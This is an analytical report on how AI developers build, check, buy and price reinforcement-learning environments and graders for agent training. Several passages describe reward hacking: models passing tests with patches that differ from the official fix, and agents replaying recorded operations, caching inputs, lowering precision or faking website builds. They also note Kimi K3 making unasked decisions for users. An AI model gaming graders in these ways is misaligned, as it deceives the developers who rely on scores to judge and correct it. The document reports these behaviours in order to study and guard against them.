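If a collection has 900 sound tasks and 100 broken tasks that nobody can pass, a model that solves 80% of the sound tasks leaves 180 of them unsolved. Broken tasks then make up 36% of the unsolved tasks. If the model improves to 95%, only 45 sound tasks remain unsolved and the broken share rises to 69%. A developer with a large collection can therefore run short of sound tasks that are hard enough for its model.

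Faulty tasks affect training most when the model sometimes passes them, because the resulting updates can reward the wrong thing. Dropping the tasks that the model never solves is easy, but it doesn't remove these faults, and never-solved tasks produce no update anyway. In one case, a bug report called for a warning message without specifying its wording, but the tests required one exact sentence. The model added a warning in all eight rollouts of one group, but passed only in the two where it reproduced that sentence.

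Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the remedy by training a 9-billion-parameter model on different sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The table shows average success rates on two benchmarks built from other repositories.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
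| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |

The differences are modest, and scores from individual runs on the original and audited sets overlap on each benchmark. On a separate set of 100 problems, the model trained on the original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while the one trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0%. The last 50 steps made the first model worse, which is small-scale but direct evidence that faulty tasks can waste computing power.

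A grader that works for one model may also fail for a stronger one. When Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix, it succeeded on 22% of 49 tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 58%. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed grader stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep revising their graders.

### Checking can take longer than building

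Barber and Denain's 18 interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations." The main operational difficulty was producing more tasks without lowering their quality. Finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. One researcher described having to keep contractors motivated, stop them from handing the work to language models, and make sure someone had really verified each task.

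The repair of SWE-Bench Pro shows how long careful checking takes. According to Dan and colleagues, 23 engineers spent a total of 404 hours on the 200 tasks that the final audits flagged, or about two hours per task. Whenever they corrected an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve the task from the new text. By comparison, SWE-Gym's tasks took about five minutes each to prepare.

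At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, two hours of checking costs $200, the low end of what a new task costs. A lack of people who can find the faults is therefore a more likely obstacle than money. Some faults are hard to find in advance, and Zarov and colleagues discovered many kinds only when their model exploited them during training. Repairs can also make tests too strict. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write stricter tests, 62% of them rejected the correct fix.

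### Grading work without one right answer

Tests work best when someone can specify the correct result in advance. Two lawyers can write strong arguments for opposite sides of a case, and the ruling also depends on the facts and the judge. Code design raises a similar problem, because a program can pass every test and still be hard to modify a year later. The Qwen Team adds that people often can't say everything they want until they see a result that is missing something.

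One alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model scores. A rubric for a legal brief might ask whether it cites the controlling precedent, answers the strongest opposing argument and requests a remedy the court can grant. Rubrics allow for many good answers and give partial credit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Viswanathan and colleagues in which graders using checklists trained better models than specialised scoring models did, even though the checklist graders were less accurate on a standard test.

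Rubrics can fail because the scoring model is too lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose study is also in Gupta and Joshi's review, compared a weak scoring model with a panel of frontier models. On science rubrics, the weak model had a false-positive rate of 19.8% and a false-negative rate of 4.4%. With training on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%.

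A stronger scoring model avoided that rise, but it couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. When other models compared answers without the rubric, they still rated the untrained model's answers higher on 78% of prompts. In the legal example, a brief could satisfy all three criteria and still be badly organised and unpersuasive.

Grading can improve when the grader tests how the work behaves. For web pages, the Qwen Team replaced a grader that only read the code, and tended to reward longer code, with an agent that opened the page in a browser and used it. The agent was harder to fool in this way. A legal brief can't be tested by running it. For GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, OpenAI uses trained people to judge each piece of work as a whole, which it calls resource-intensive. Training would need far more grading than a benchmark does. Golubev and colleagues generated 3,000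 rollouts in each round of their first training stage. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each rollout, they would need 500 hours to grade a single round.

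## Can AI models build the environments?

Building and checking tasks by hand takes more expert time than most developers can organise, so many now have language models do much of the work. If models can do it well, the shortage of environments may be temporary, because each better model could build better environments for the next. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, described training in a mixture of real and synthetic environments. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains in more detail how a large developer generates synthetic environments.

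### DeepSeek's pipeline, step by step

DeepSeek gave an AI agent a category of task, such as trip planning, and a sandbox with a command line and a search tool.

1. The agent found relevant data on the internet, or generated it, and stored it in a database. For trips, this meant cities, hotels, restaurants and attractions.
2. It wrote tools for using the data, such as a function that lists a city's hotels.
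3. It proposed a simple task, together with one Python function that solves the task and another that checks the answer. The solution could call the tools and do calculations but could not read the database directly, so an agent with only the tools could solve the task too. If the checker rejected the solution, the agent rewrote one or the other until they agreed.
4. It made the task harder in rounds, updating the solution and the checker each time and adding tools when the existing ones were not enough.
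5. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

This left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks.

In one task, an agent must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two meals must total less than 350 yuan, both restaurants need at least four stars, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The limits are looser if the hotel is cheaper. In a city with 20 hotels, 20 attractions and 50 restaurants, there would be 980,000 possible plans for that day alone, but the checker only has to look up the few items in the submitted plan. DeepSeek wanted tasks that are hard to solve and easy to check, because a model can write a sound checker for such a task even if it usually fails to solve it.

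The limit of 100 attempts in step 5 is generous, since a task with a 2% pass rate still has an 87% chance of surviving it. But it takes a lot of computing power, because 100 attempts at each of the surviving tasks comes to about 440,000 rollouts.

The last step removes impossible tasks, but it can't remove tasks with lenient checkers, because a model that exploits a loophole also counts as solving the task. Step 3 has a similar weakness because the same agent writes the instruction, the solution and the checker. If it doesn't account for a restaurant being closed on Wednesdays, all three will contain the same error and still be consistent with each other.

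### Harder than their author can solve

DeepSeek tested several models on 50 of the generated tasks, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the model that had built them.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within two | Solved within four |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 47% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51% | 65% | 74% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 62% | 75% | 82% |

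A model can therefore set problems that it usually can't solve. This is probably because the builder can see the database and adds constraints to a plan it already has, while the solver has to find a plan through the tools. The tasks also vary in difficulty, as training requires. If they had all been equally hard for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, it would have solved 40% within four attempts instead of 26%.

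DeepSeek also tested the generated tasks on their own. It took a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that had finished supervised training and gave it reinforcement learning on only those tasks. The model improved substantially on three benchmarks of tool use, one with simulated customers and two with tools for services such as code hosting. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had received reinforcement learning only in search and coding environments, which did not improve its results on the same benchmarks.

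The result agrees with He and colleagues' finding that adding new kinds of software helps more than adding tasks in familiar software. The comparison is less controlled than their experiments, because the two DeepSeek models came from separate training runs. The supervised training had also included examples from a specialist model that DeepSeek had trained on general agent tasks, so the starting model had already been trained on some of this kind of work.

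### What the models did not build

The generated environments supplied only about 5% of the roughly 85,000 agent tasks that DeepSeek used.

| Kind of task | Number | Software | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| Repairing code repositories | 24,667 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| Solving problems with a code notebook | 5,908 | Real | Taken from the internet |
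| General tool use | 4,417 | Written by models | Written by models |

Models still did much of the preparation for the rest. For the coding tasks, DeepSeek collected millions of pairs of bug reports and the changes that resolved them from GitHub. It used fixed rules and a language model to remove pairs that lacked a reasonable description, a fix or a test. An agent then installed the software each repository depends on and ran the repository's tests. DeepSeek accepted the resulting environment if the original fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had passed before. This produced tens of thousands of environments in languages including Python, Java and C++.

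Automating this preparation saves less labour than it sounds. At SWE-Gym's rate of five minutes per task, people could have prepared DeepSeek's 24,667 tasks in about 2,000 hours, or one person's working year. Finding unfair tests and vague instructions takes more work, and DeepSeek's acceptance rule can't do it. If a quarter of the tasks needed the two hours that engineers spent on each flagged task in SWE-Bench Pro, the repairs would take about 12,000 hours.

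### Environments, images and sandboxes

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, gave a much larger figure when it released its M2.5 model in early 2026. It said it had turned most of the company's own tasks and workspaces into "hundreds of thousands" of training environments. It also reported training on more than 200,000 coding environments in over ten programming languages.

A company's workspaces presumably share many of the same programs, so most of them are probably closer to tasks than to environments by Zhang and colleagues' standard. MiniMax has also counted in more than one way. Its *Forge*, an account of the training system, gives a total of more than 100,000 for harnesses and environments together. The system supports hundreds of kinds of harness, and a repository used with three of them could count once or three times.

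The number of sandboxes is an even worse guide. Training and testing Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 took 51,219,741 sandboxes, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an engineer's reading of the model's technical report. They came from 1,505,678 images, saved disks that can each start any number of identical sandboxes. That is about 34 sandboxes per image, and a single task can easily use that many. For example, a task with 16 rollouts, each graded in a separate copy of its sandbox, would use 32. At 3 million sandboxes a day, one of DeepSeek's server units would start 51 million in 17 days.

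The number of images doesn't equal the number of environments either. Saving one repository before each of ten bug fixes produces ten images, while a single image of a spreadsheet program can serve hundreds of tasks. The 1.5 million images do suggest heavy automation, because preparing them by hand at five minutes each would take 125,000 hours.

Moonshot also varied other parts of the training. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train nine models, one for each combination of three fields (general, agentic and coding work) and three levels of reasoning effort, and then using all nine to teach a single model. Moonshot also changed the harness between groups of tasks, so the model had to cope with different tools, instructions and ways of managing its history. In He and colleagues' terms, this adds new structure but does not add new worlds.

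Writing its graders took a good deal of knowledge about how agents cheat. In tasks that ask for faster chip code, the grader compares the result with an expert's version and penalises replaying recorded operations, storing earlier inputs and lowering numerical precision. In website tasks, the agent earns nothing if the site fails to build or the agent has faked it. A model asked to write a grader might not anticipate these tricks.

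### Software written by a model

Generating a small environment is now very cheap. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) started from public collections of tool-use tasks and used a language model to infer what software each task would need. For example, a request to move a flight requires a booking system with passengers, flights and rules. The model planned each system's data and rules, then wrote the system as a Python program whose functions serve as the agent's tools.

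A testing agent that couldn't see the code then made 100 calls to the program, including invalid ones such as trying to delete a file that didn't exist. A checking agent read the code and judged whether each call had worked. Song and colleagues discarded programs that scored below 85%, which left 191 environments with about 19 tools each. For every task, a model wrote the starting data, an instruction and a list of conditions, with a short function to test each condition at the end of the task. The reward is the share of conditions met, so an agent can reach the goal by any route.

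An environment cost about $1.02 in model calls and a task about 6 cents. At those rates, all 191 environments and roughly 7,000 tasks would cost about $640. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 for a single task. Three-quarters of each environment's cost went to the testing and checking agents.

The cheap environments helped. Supervised training on a larger model's rollouts raised Qwen3-8B's score from 28.9% to 37.0% on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 41.9%. The model gained only half as much on a customer-service benchmark that depends on reasoning about complicated rules. In a separate test with supervised training, most of the benefit came from the first 20 environments.

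Faults in the programs could explain part of this. Rollouts averaged about 15 steps. If a program just met the 85% threshold, and ordinary calls failed as often as the test calls, only 9% of rollouts would avoid every fault. Ordinary calls probably fail less often, because the test calls deliberately include awkward cases. Song and colleagues also point out that the model may invent business rules that differ from those of real companies, and that the programs don't reproduce slow responses, network failures or the typical errors of real systems. An agent trained only in such programs gets little practice at recovering when a request times out.

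In *ToolVerse*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) created each solution before the task it solves. They had a model turn published tool descriptions into sets of working tools, each with a small mock database, and kept the sets that passed automatic tests. This left 422 environments with about 4,400 tools in total. A model then drew a graph of which tools depend on which. For example, the booking tool needs a flight number from the flight search. An algorithm picked tools that didn't depend on any others, then added tools that those made usable, until it had a long chain. It filled in the details from the database, and a model wrote a user request that the chain would satisfy.

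Every task therefore comes with a working solution, and the grader can identify which turn went wrong, so it can credit only the good turns in a rollout. Qwen3-8B reached 37.5% on the same multi-turn benchmark when training scored turns separately, compared with 35.3% under ordinary GRPO in the same environments.

The drawback is that the agent must reproduce the planned calls. If the plan lists every hotel and then picks the cheapest, an agent that finds the same hotel with a price search gets no reward for that turn. Song and colleagues reject this kind of grading because a task can have several correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues' rule can also be too lenient, because it checks only that the required calls are present. Under their definition, an agent that books the right flight and a second, unwanted one would still get full credit.

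Their results support using more environments. After training in 100 of them, the model scored 27.3% on a newer customer-service benchmark, slightly below its score before training, but after training in all 422 it scored 32.4%.

### Keeping generated tasks hard and sound

A generated task is useful only if its difficulty suits the model being trained. Zhou and colleagues kept tasks that another model solved at least once in eight attempts. They chose that model because it was about as capable as the models they wanted to train. DeepSeek used a stricter test for its search questions. One agent explored an obscure subject on the web and wrote a question with an answer, then several other agents tried to answer the question. DeepSeek kept it only if a checking agent confirmed the first agent's answer and found all the others wrong.

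This selects for hard questions, but also for questions with wrong reference answers, because even correct attempts won't match them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated questions have a wrong reference answer, and all the attempts fail on 10% of the other 950. Without the checking agent, 145 questions would survive, and about a third of them would be faulty. The checker, which is also a language model, matters more as the questions get harder.

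These filters also measure difficulty at one moment, so the measurements go out of date as the model improves. Zeng and colleagues' hand-built generators avoid this by producing harder problems as the model succeeds. That works when a problem can be made harder by adding more of the same, such as more items to sort or more conditions on a trip. It is much harder to automate for a legal argument or a negotiation, where a harder case may need a different kind of difficulty.

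### A language model in place of the software

Instead of writing the program, developers can also have a language model simulate it. The agent sends a command, and the model replies with what the software would probably have returned. Developers can simulate almost any software this way, including systems they can't access.

Song and colleagues rate this approach as easy to expand and control, but not consistent, reproducible or transparent. A real program stores its state, whereas a simulator usually must infer it from the conversation so far. If an agent cancels an order and looks it up thirty steps later, the simulator may show the order as still active. The agent then gets a low score for correct work, much like the sales agent in Auriel W's example of stale data. A simulator may also accept a command that the real program would reject, which rewards the agent for a habit that would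 fail in the real program. Each simulated reply also takes a model's computing time, while a small program needs almost none.

Both teams therefore keep the software in code and use language models to play the people. In some of Song and colleagues' tasks, a simulated user reveals what it wants only gradually. Supervised training on rollouts of these conversations raised Qwen3-8B's score on requests with missing details from 22.0% to 30.5%, compared with 23.5% after training on rollouts without conversations. Simulated users can evidently teach an agent to ask questions, but they are less likely to teach it how to deal with customers who contradict themselves or give up, unless developers simulate that behavior too.

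### Learning from real use

Real use would supply tasks that nobody has to invent. *DeepSeek-V3.2* states that the instructions for its search and coding tasks did not come from users. MiniMax went further by drawing on its own staff's work. Its M2.5 model completes 30% of the company's tasks and writes 80% of its new code, so the company can see where the model fails at work that people want done. Kimi (2026) bases some of its internal tests on problems that keep coming up when users work with its agents, and these problems could also be turned into training tasks.

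Training directly on users' sessions is harder. GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point, but a user wants an email to a client sent only once. The developer can copy the starting state into a sandbox and write a grader, but that means building an environment. Or it can treat the user's reaction to a single attempt as the reward, for example whether a programmer keeps or undoes a change. This is close to the grounded reward that Silver and Sutton want, but people sometimes approve work that only looks right, and a model trained on their approval may learn to produce such work.

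Kimi K3's weaknesses show why real use matters. Kimi warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when a request is unclear, which it attributes to training on long, difficult tasks. If every training instruction is complete and the grader scores only the result, training gives no reward for stopping to ask. Kimi also concedes that K3 gives users a noticeably worse experience than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, despite competitive benchmark scores.

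### Have expert-built tasks won?

Mechanize predicted in August 2025 that developers would move from cheap generated tasks to ones that specialists spend months crafting. DeepSeek's record is evidence against this, because models wrote or prepared most of its 85,000 tasks. At Mechanize's figure of $2,400 per task, all 85,000 would have cost about $200 million.

MiniMax's record is mixed. For office work, it had senior professionals in finance, law and the social sciences design requirements, help set standards and contribute directly to the data. Mechanize's argument is strongest for this kind of work. But experts can also write standards that apply to thousands of generated tasks, which takes far less of their time than writing each task.

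The forecast therefore looks wrong about most training tasks, at least at the developers that publish their methods. It could still be right about the hardest tasks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which don't publish comparable breakdowns.

Another argument against expensive environments is that they lose their value once models have the skills they train. DeepSeek's tasks were already losing value when it published them. GPT-5 solved 62% of the sample at the first attempt and 82% within four, so it passed roughly three-quarters of its attempts at the tasks it solved at least once. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would have moved on to harder tasks at about that point. DeepSeek's own model could still learn much from the same pool, however.

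A developer can reuse an old environment when it trains a new model from scratch, and Mechanize assumes five such uses in its estimate. But once the developer has saved enough good rollouts of a skill, it can often train the new model on those instead. DeepSeek trained specialist models for six fields and used examples they produced to train its final model, which performed almost as well as the specialists even before its own reinforcement learning.

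The software can still be useful after a model has mastered its original tasks. For example, if booking simple trips is no longer a challenge, the same booking system can be used for harder ones. DeepSeek kept an average of only 2.4 tasks per generated environment, so most of that software could probably support many more.

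## Who builds, buys and owns environments?

Language models can now write many environments, but AI companies still pay people and other firms to build them. The builders are specialist start-ups, firms that recruit experts in large numbers, the makers of the software that agents learn to use, and teams inside the AI companies.

More than 35 start-ups were selling environments in January 2026, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). Almost all had only early-stage funding, fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some hire overseas programmers to copy sites such as DoorDash. Others rebuild workplace programs such as Slack, Gmail and Salesforce. Builders can combine these so that, for example, a coding agent halfway through a job gets a Slack message asking for an extra feature. HUD instead sells tools that let builders use an existing program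 without rewriting it. The tools wrap the program in a container and add a layer that turns the agent's commands, such as a click at a given point, into actions in the program.

Investors are still funding such companies. Bespoke Labs, which simulates whole firms, including their codebases, server logs, support tickets and email, has raised $40 million (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato raised $16 million in October 2026, bringing its total to $19 million. It pays professionals in fields such as accounting and healthcare administration to rebuild their own jobs as simulations (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Plato checks whether an agent followed the rules as well as whether it got the right result.

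Surge, Mercor, Turing and Handshake used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now sell environments too. Their main contribution is people, and one founder told Barber and Denain that "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a large project faster than an AI company could hire for it. Engineers build the software, then a lawyer or accountant designs the tasks, writes the expected solutions and often sets the grading criteria.

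Mercor is much larger than the start-ups. In November its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion and that its network had more than five million experts. Earlier in the year it bought Deeptune, a start-up whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Mercor can therefore supply both the software and the experts who write tasks for it. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Foody had personally invested in Deeptune before the purchase, which raised a question about conflicts of interest.

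Software companies know their own products' rules and unusual cases better than any outsider. Anthropic partners with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI partners with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think such partners probably often help build environments or tasks, but they don't know the terms.

### Why AI companies do the work themselves

One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies had recently brought "substantially more" of this work in-house. Avoiding vendors' margins is one reason. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its experts, and its gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. On a $1,000 order, a developer that hired the same experts at the same pay would save at most $330, and it would have to recruit, manage and check them itself.

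Doing this work in-house is easier to justify for a company that buys a lot of it. OpenAI is building its own human-data team to rely less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake, according to Kourabi and Patel, and already runs a private contractor platform called Feather. Elon Musk's xAI has advertised for "AI tutors" since it started.

Secrecy is another reason for AI companies to build their own environments, because a vendor can infer a customer's plans from its orders. AI companies also have more expertise than most vendors in some fields, especially AI research. Some can build tasks from what their users do. Kourabi and Patel say such data lets Cursor, which makes a programming tool, train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources.

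### What the prices buy

The published prices come from interviews and analysts' reports from early 2026.

| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of a simple website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Clone of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task | Mostly $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One contract | $300,000–500,000, or often $1 million or more per quarter | Barber and Denain |
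| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the shared price | Barber and Denain |

Whether the software or the tasks cost more depends on the product. If a developer wants 200 tasks at $500 each, the tasks cost $100,000. That is five times the cost of the software for a simple website clone, but only a third of the cost of a $300,000 copy of Slack. The buyer of the Slack copy therefore has reason to keep adding tasks to it.

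OpenAI bought hundreds of website clones for its ChatGPT Agent, each as a one-time purchase, according to Kourabi and Patel. Even 500 clones at $20,000 each would cost only $10 million, so simple websites can't account for environment budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars.

Coding environments have a different cost structure because the software already exists. Demand for them is high, and Kourabi and Patel believe it is leading buyers to acquire failed start-ups for their private code. The value of such code can be roughly estimated from the public collection that Golubev and colleagues started from. It contains 21,336 tasks drawn from about 450,000 proposed code changes in 30,000 repositories, a yield of just under 5%. At that rate, a failed start-up with 2,000 past changes would supply about 95 tasks, worth between $19,000 and $190,000 at the usual prices.

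The real value could be higher because developers can make more tasks by planting new bugs in the same code, and because a model is unlikely to have seen a private repository's fixes during pretraining.

### When an exclusive deal makes sense

A vendor can sell the same environment to several developers or exclusively to one. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much. According to Kourabi and Patel, most of the start-ups keep their environments closed and supply them under exclusive contracts.

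One reason start-ups sell tasks exclusively is that they have few customers. If a shared task sells for $400, an exclusive one sells for $1,600 to $2,000. A start-up with three customers would earn at most $1,200 by selling the shared version to all of them, less than from one exclusive sale. Sharing earns more only with more than four or five buyers, and few start-ups have that many customers.

The developer could buy five shared tasks for the same $2,000. Exclusivity makes sense if keeping one task from rivals is worth more than training on four others. This is more likely when the task teaches a rare skill than when it uses a clone of a delivery site, which a rival could commission for $20,000.

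Exclusivity may also explain some of the tenfold range in task prices. Barber and Denain don't separate shared from exclusive deals in their figure of $200 to $2,000, so a $2,000 task could be a $400 task sold with exclusive rights. A high price is therefore poor evidence of quality unless the terms of the deal are known.

A vendor that sells one customer exclusive rights to a set of accounting tasks can still use what it learned to write new ones for another, unless its contract forbids that too. Some vendors also sell ready-made collections. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarises investigations by Forbes, which describes standardised datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers, and the newsletter ChinaTalk, which reports that vendors may adapt or reuse environments.

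### How much do developers spend?

The figure of more than $1 billion for Anthropic comes from a September 2025 report in The Information, according to Barber and Denain. The report describes a discussion, not a payment, but the amount was very large for the market at the time. Mercor's gross revenue from all its data work was only about $360 million in 2025.

Vendors' revenue has grown quickly since then. Mercor's gross revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, as Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of it, or $559 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, puts Mercor's annualised gross revenue at $3 billion by the end of October.

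Annualised revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, so it overstates a growing company's sales for the year. Mercor's annualised figure of $2 billion in June implies monthly sales of about $167 million, and the October figure implies $250 million. If sales rose steadily between those months and then stayed level, Mercor's sales for 2026 would be about $2 billion.

Kourabi and Patel believed in January that Surge's annualised revenue was close to $1 billion. Mercor and Surge may therefore take in around $3 billion between them in 2026, but this covers all their data work, including rating models' answers and writing tests. If a third of it came from environments and tasks, the two companies would earn $1 billion from that work across all their customers, not counting what developers spend with the start-ups and on their own teams. These figures make a billion-dollar budget at a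 single developer more believable than it was in 2025, but they don't confirm that Anthropic spent that much.

Chinese developers are customers too. Forbes estimates that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes. Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate doesn't list spending on environments separately. One vendor, AfterQuery, gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, which cites the same Forbes article. Mercor got only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers. If that share held for the half-year, Mercor earned about $12 million from them in that period.

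Vendors also plan to spend heavily on the data they use to build practice environments. The AI training firm micro1 said in October 2026 that it would spend $1 billion on company data for this purpose, Stanciuc reports. Like Anthropic's reported figure, this is a plan, but it would lead vendors to compete to buy ordinary companies' records.

In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic disclosed plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If it spent $1 billion a year on environments for ten years, the total would be less than 2% of that sum.

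### Knowing what a model trained on

A vendor can own an environment without knowing how its customer uses it. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" whether customers used the company's environments for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for supervised training. Another founder thought that developers behind the frontier leaned towards supervised training, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. Only the developer knows which tasks it kept, how often it used them and whether they improved the model. This knowledge may be worth more than the tasks, since it helps the developer decide what to order next.

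Developers reveal some of their data needs when they place orders with contractors. When Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, one of the largest data contractors, several other developers mostly stopped buying from Scale. Kourabi and Patel explain that these developers didn't want Meta to have access to the data they demanded most. Scale's revenue was above $1.4 billion in 2024, so they were willing to give up a very large supplier to protect that information.

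Forbes' account of the Chinese market shows that a single order can reveal a buyer's priorities. Roko's Basilisk reports that Tencent had prepared a request for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. A rival that saw the request would learn these three priorities without seeing any tasks.

Information can also leak when a vendor is hacked. In March 2026, attackers breached Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* treats the breach as a threat to the lead that American developers get from specialised data. Developers that use a large vendor don't have to recruit experts themselves, but when several share the same vendor, one attack can expose the plans of more than one developer.

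People outside the industry know even less about what went into a model, since the leading American developers publish nothing like DeepSeek's breakdown of its tasks. Vendors' publications add only a little information. In September 2026, Mercor published a guide to training an open-weight Qwen model on 1,928 tasks prepared by Mercor's specialists. According to EconoTimes, the model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16% to 27%. The guide gives an example of how one vendor's tasks can improve a model, but it doesn't identify the tasks any developer bought.

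### Owning the software that agents imitate

Barber and Denain report that Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over a tool that shops on a user's behalf, and that it has blocked most AI agents from its site. The dispute is about agents that use the real shop, so a developer could still train an agent in a copy, but the training would be worth much less if the agent couldn't then use the real one.

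Amazon has a commercial reason to keep agents out of its shop, because an agent that shops for a user doesn't look at advertisements. Amazon can also bargain over access. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was negotiating for access to the shop, and that a deal might depend on OpenAI's use of Amazon's cloud and chips. They expected Google, Meta, Microsoft and X to restrict access to their own services as far as competition law allowed.

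Owners can also make copying harder. Google has lowered the limits on automated requests to products such as Gmail, which makes it harder for outsiders to gather material for a realistic copy. Google doesn't need copies of Gmail, Docs or Sheets, and it can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. But Kourabi and Patel think internal politics is a bigger obstacle to training on that behaviour than the technical work.

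Not every software company is resisting. Salesforce, whose product is among those that environment builders copy, invested in Mercor's November 2026 funding round, according to Foody. A software company may gain customers if agents work well in its product, but it loses revenue if agents let people avoid the pages that generate it, as Amazon fears.

### Selling to very few buyers

A start-up with three equal customers loses a third of its revenue when one leaves. This gives buyers power over which environments vendors build and in what form, even when the buyers don't own them.

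Anthropic seems to use this power deliberately. Kourabi and Patel believe that it works with more than a dozen environment companies, is often a new vendor's first customer, and sometimes advises vendors on how to build. They think it probably wants many interchangeable suppliers so that prices fall. Investors' money helps by letting start-ups sell below cost. Managing so many vendors takes effort, and Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic now requires vendors in most fields to use particular sandbox systems. A vendor that has built everything to one customer's specification may then have extra work to do before it can sell to another.

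OpenAI probably uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. Individual research teams at Google DeepMind have driven its purchases, mostly of environments for coding and computer use. A vendor might therefore find several buyers inside Google, whereas Anthropic has a central platform for dealing with vendors.

Some people at the AI companies have also personally invested in the suppliers. Bespoke Labs' investors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as well as Jeff Dean of Google DeepMind. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, invested in Plato. These investments don't give the AI companies control of the suppliers, but they may give a start-up useful contacts at its few possible customers.

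American vendors can depend less on American developers by selling to Chinese ones. ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold coding environments to Alibaba, according to EconoTimes. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The founders of micro1 and Scale AI, which compete with Mercor, have criticised its Chinese sales, as Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Foody denied that Mercor had helped anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

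Ordinary companies could become a larger group of buyers. Foody expects them to start from open-weight models and train agents on their own procedures. Mercor has told investors that start-ups and large companies outside the AI industry will bring in more revenue than foundation-model makers by 2028, and that the makers' share will fall from 91% to less than a third by 2030. Mercor made these forecasts while raising money, so they are probably optimistic.

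Mercor has so far kept a growing share of what its customers pay, despite concentrated demand. Its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子. If AI companies had plenty of equally good suppliers, they could probably have pushed that margin down. The rise is therefore weak evidence that demand for expert work is growing faster than supply, although Mercor may also have moved towards more profitable work.

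## What do open environment hubs share?

Most environment start-ups keep their work closed, but a few projects publish environments for anyone to use. The best known is the Environments Hub, which Prime Intellect opened in August 2025. In *Environments Hub* (2025), the company warned that open models would fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive and closed. Prime Intellect also rents out computing power and sells hosted training, so it benefits when more people have environments to train on.

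### From a Python package to a training run

An environment on the hub is a versioned Python package, a bundle of code that people can install with one command. It follows a specification called verifiers, which comes from a library by Will Brown of Prime Intellect. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, describe its four parts:

- The dataset has one row per task, with the instruction and whatever the grader needs, such as the right answer or a set of tests.
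- The rollout method runs the model on one row until the attempt ends, and records what happened.
- The rubric holds one or more reward functions and adds up their scores with chosen weights. A function with a weight of zero only records something, such as how many searches the agent made.
- The loading function sets everything up.

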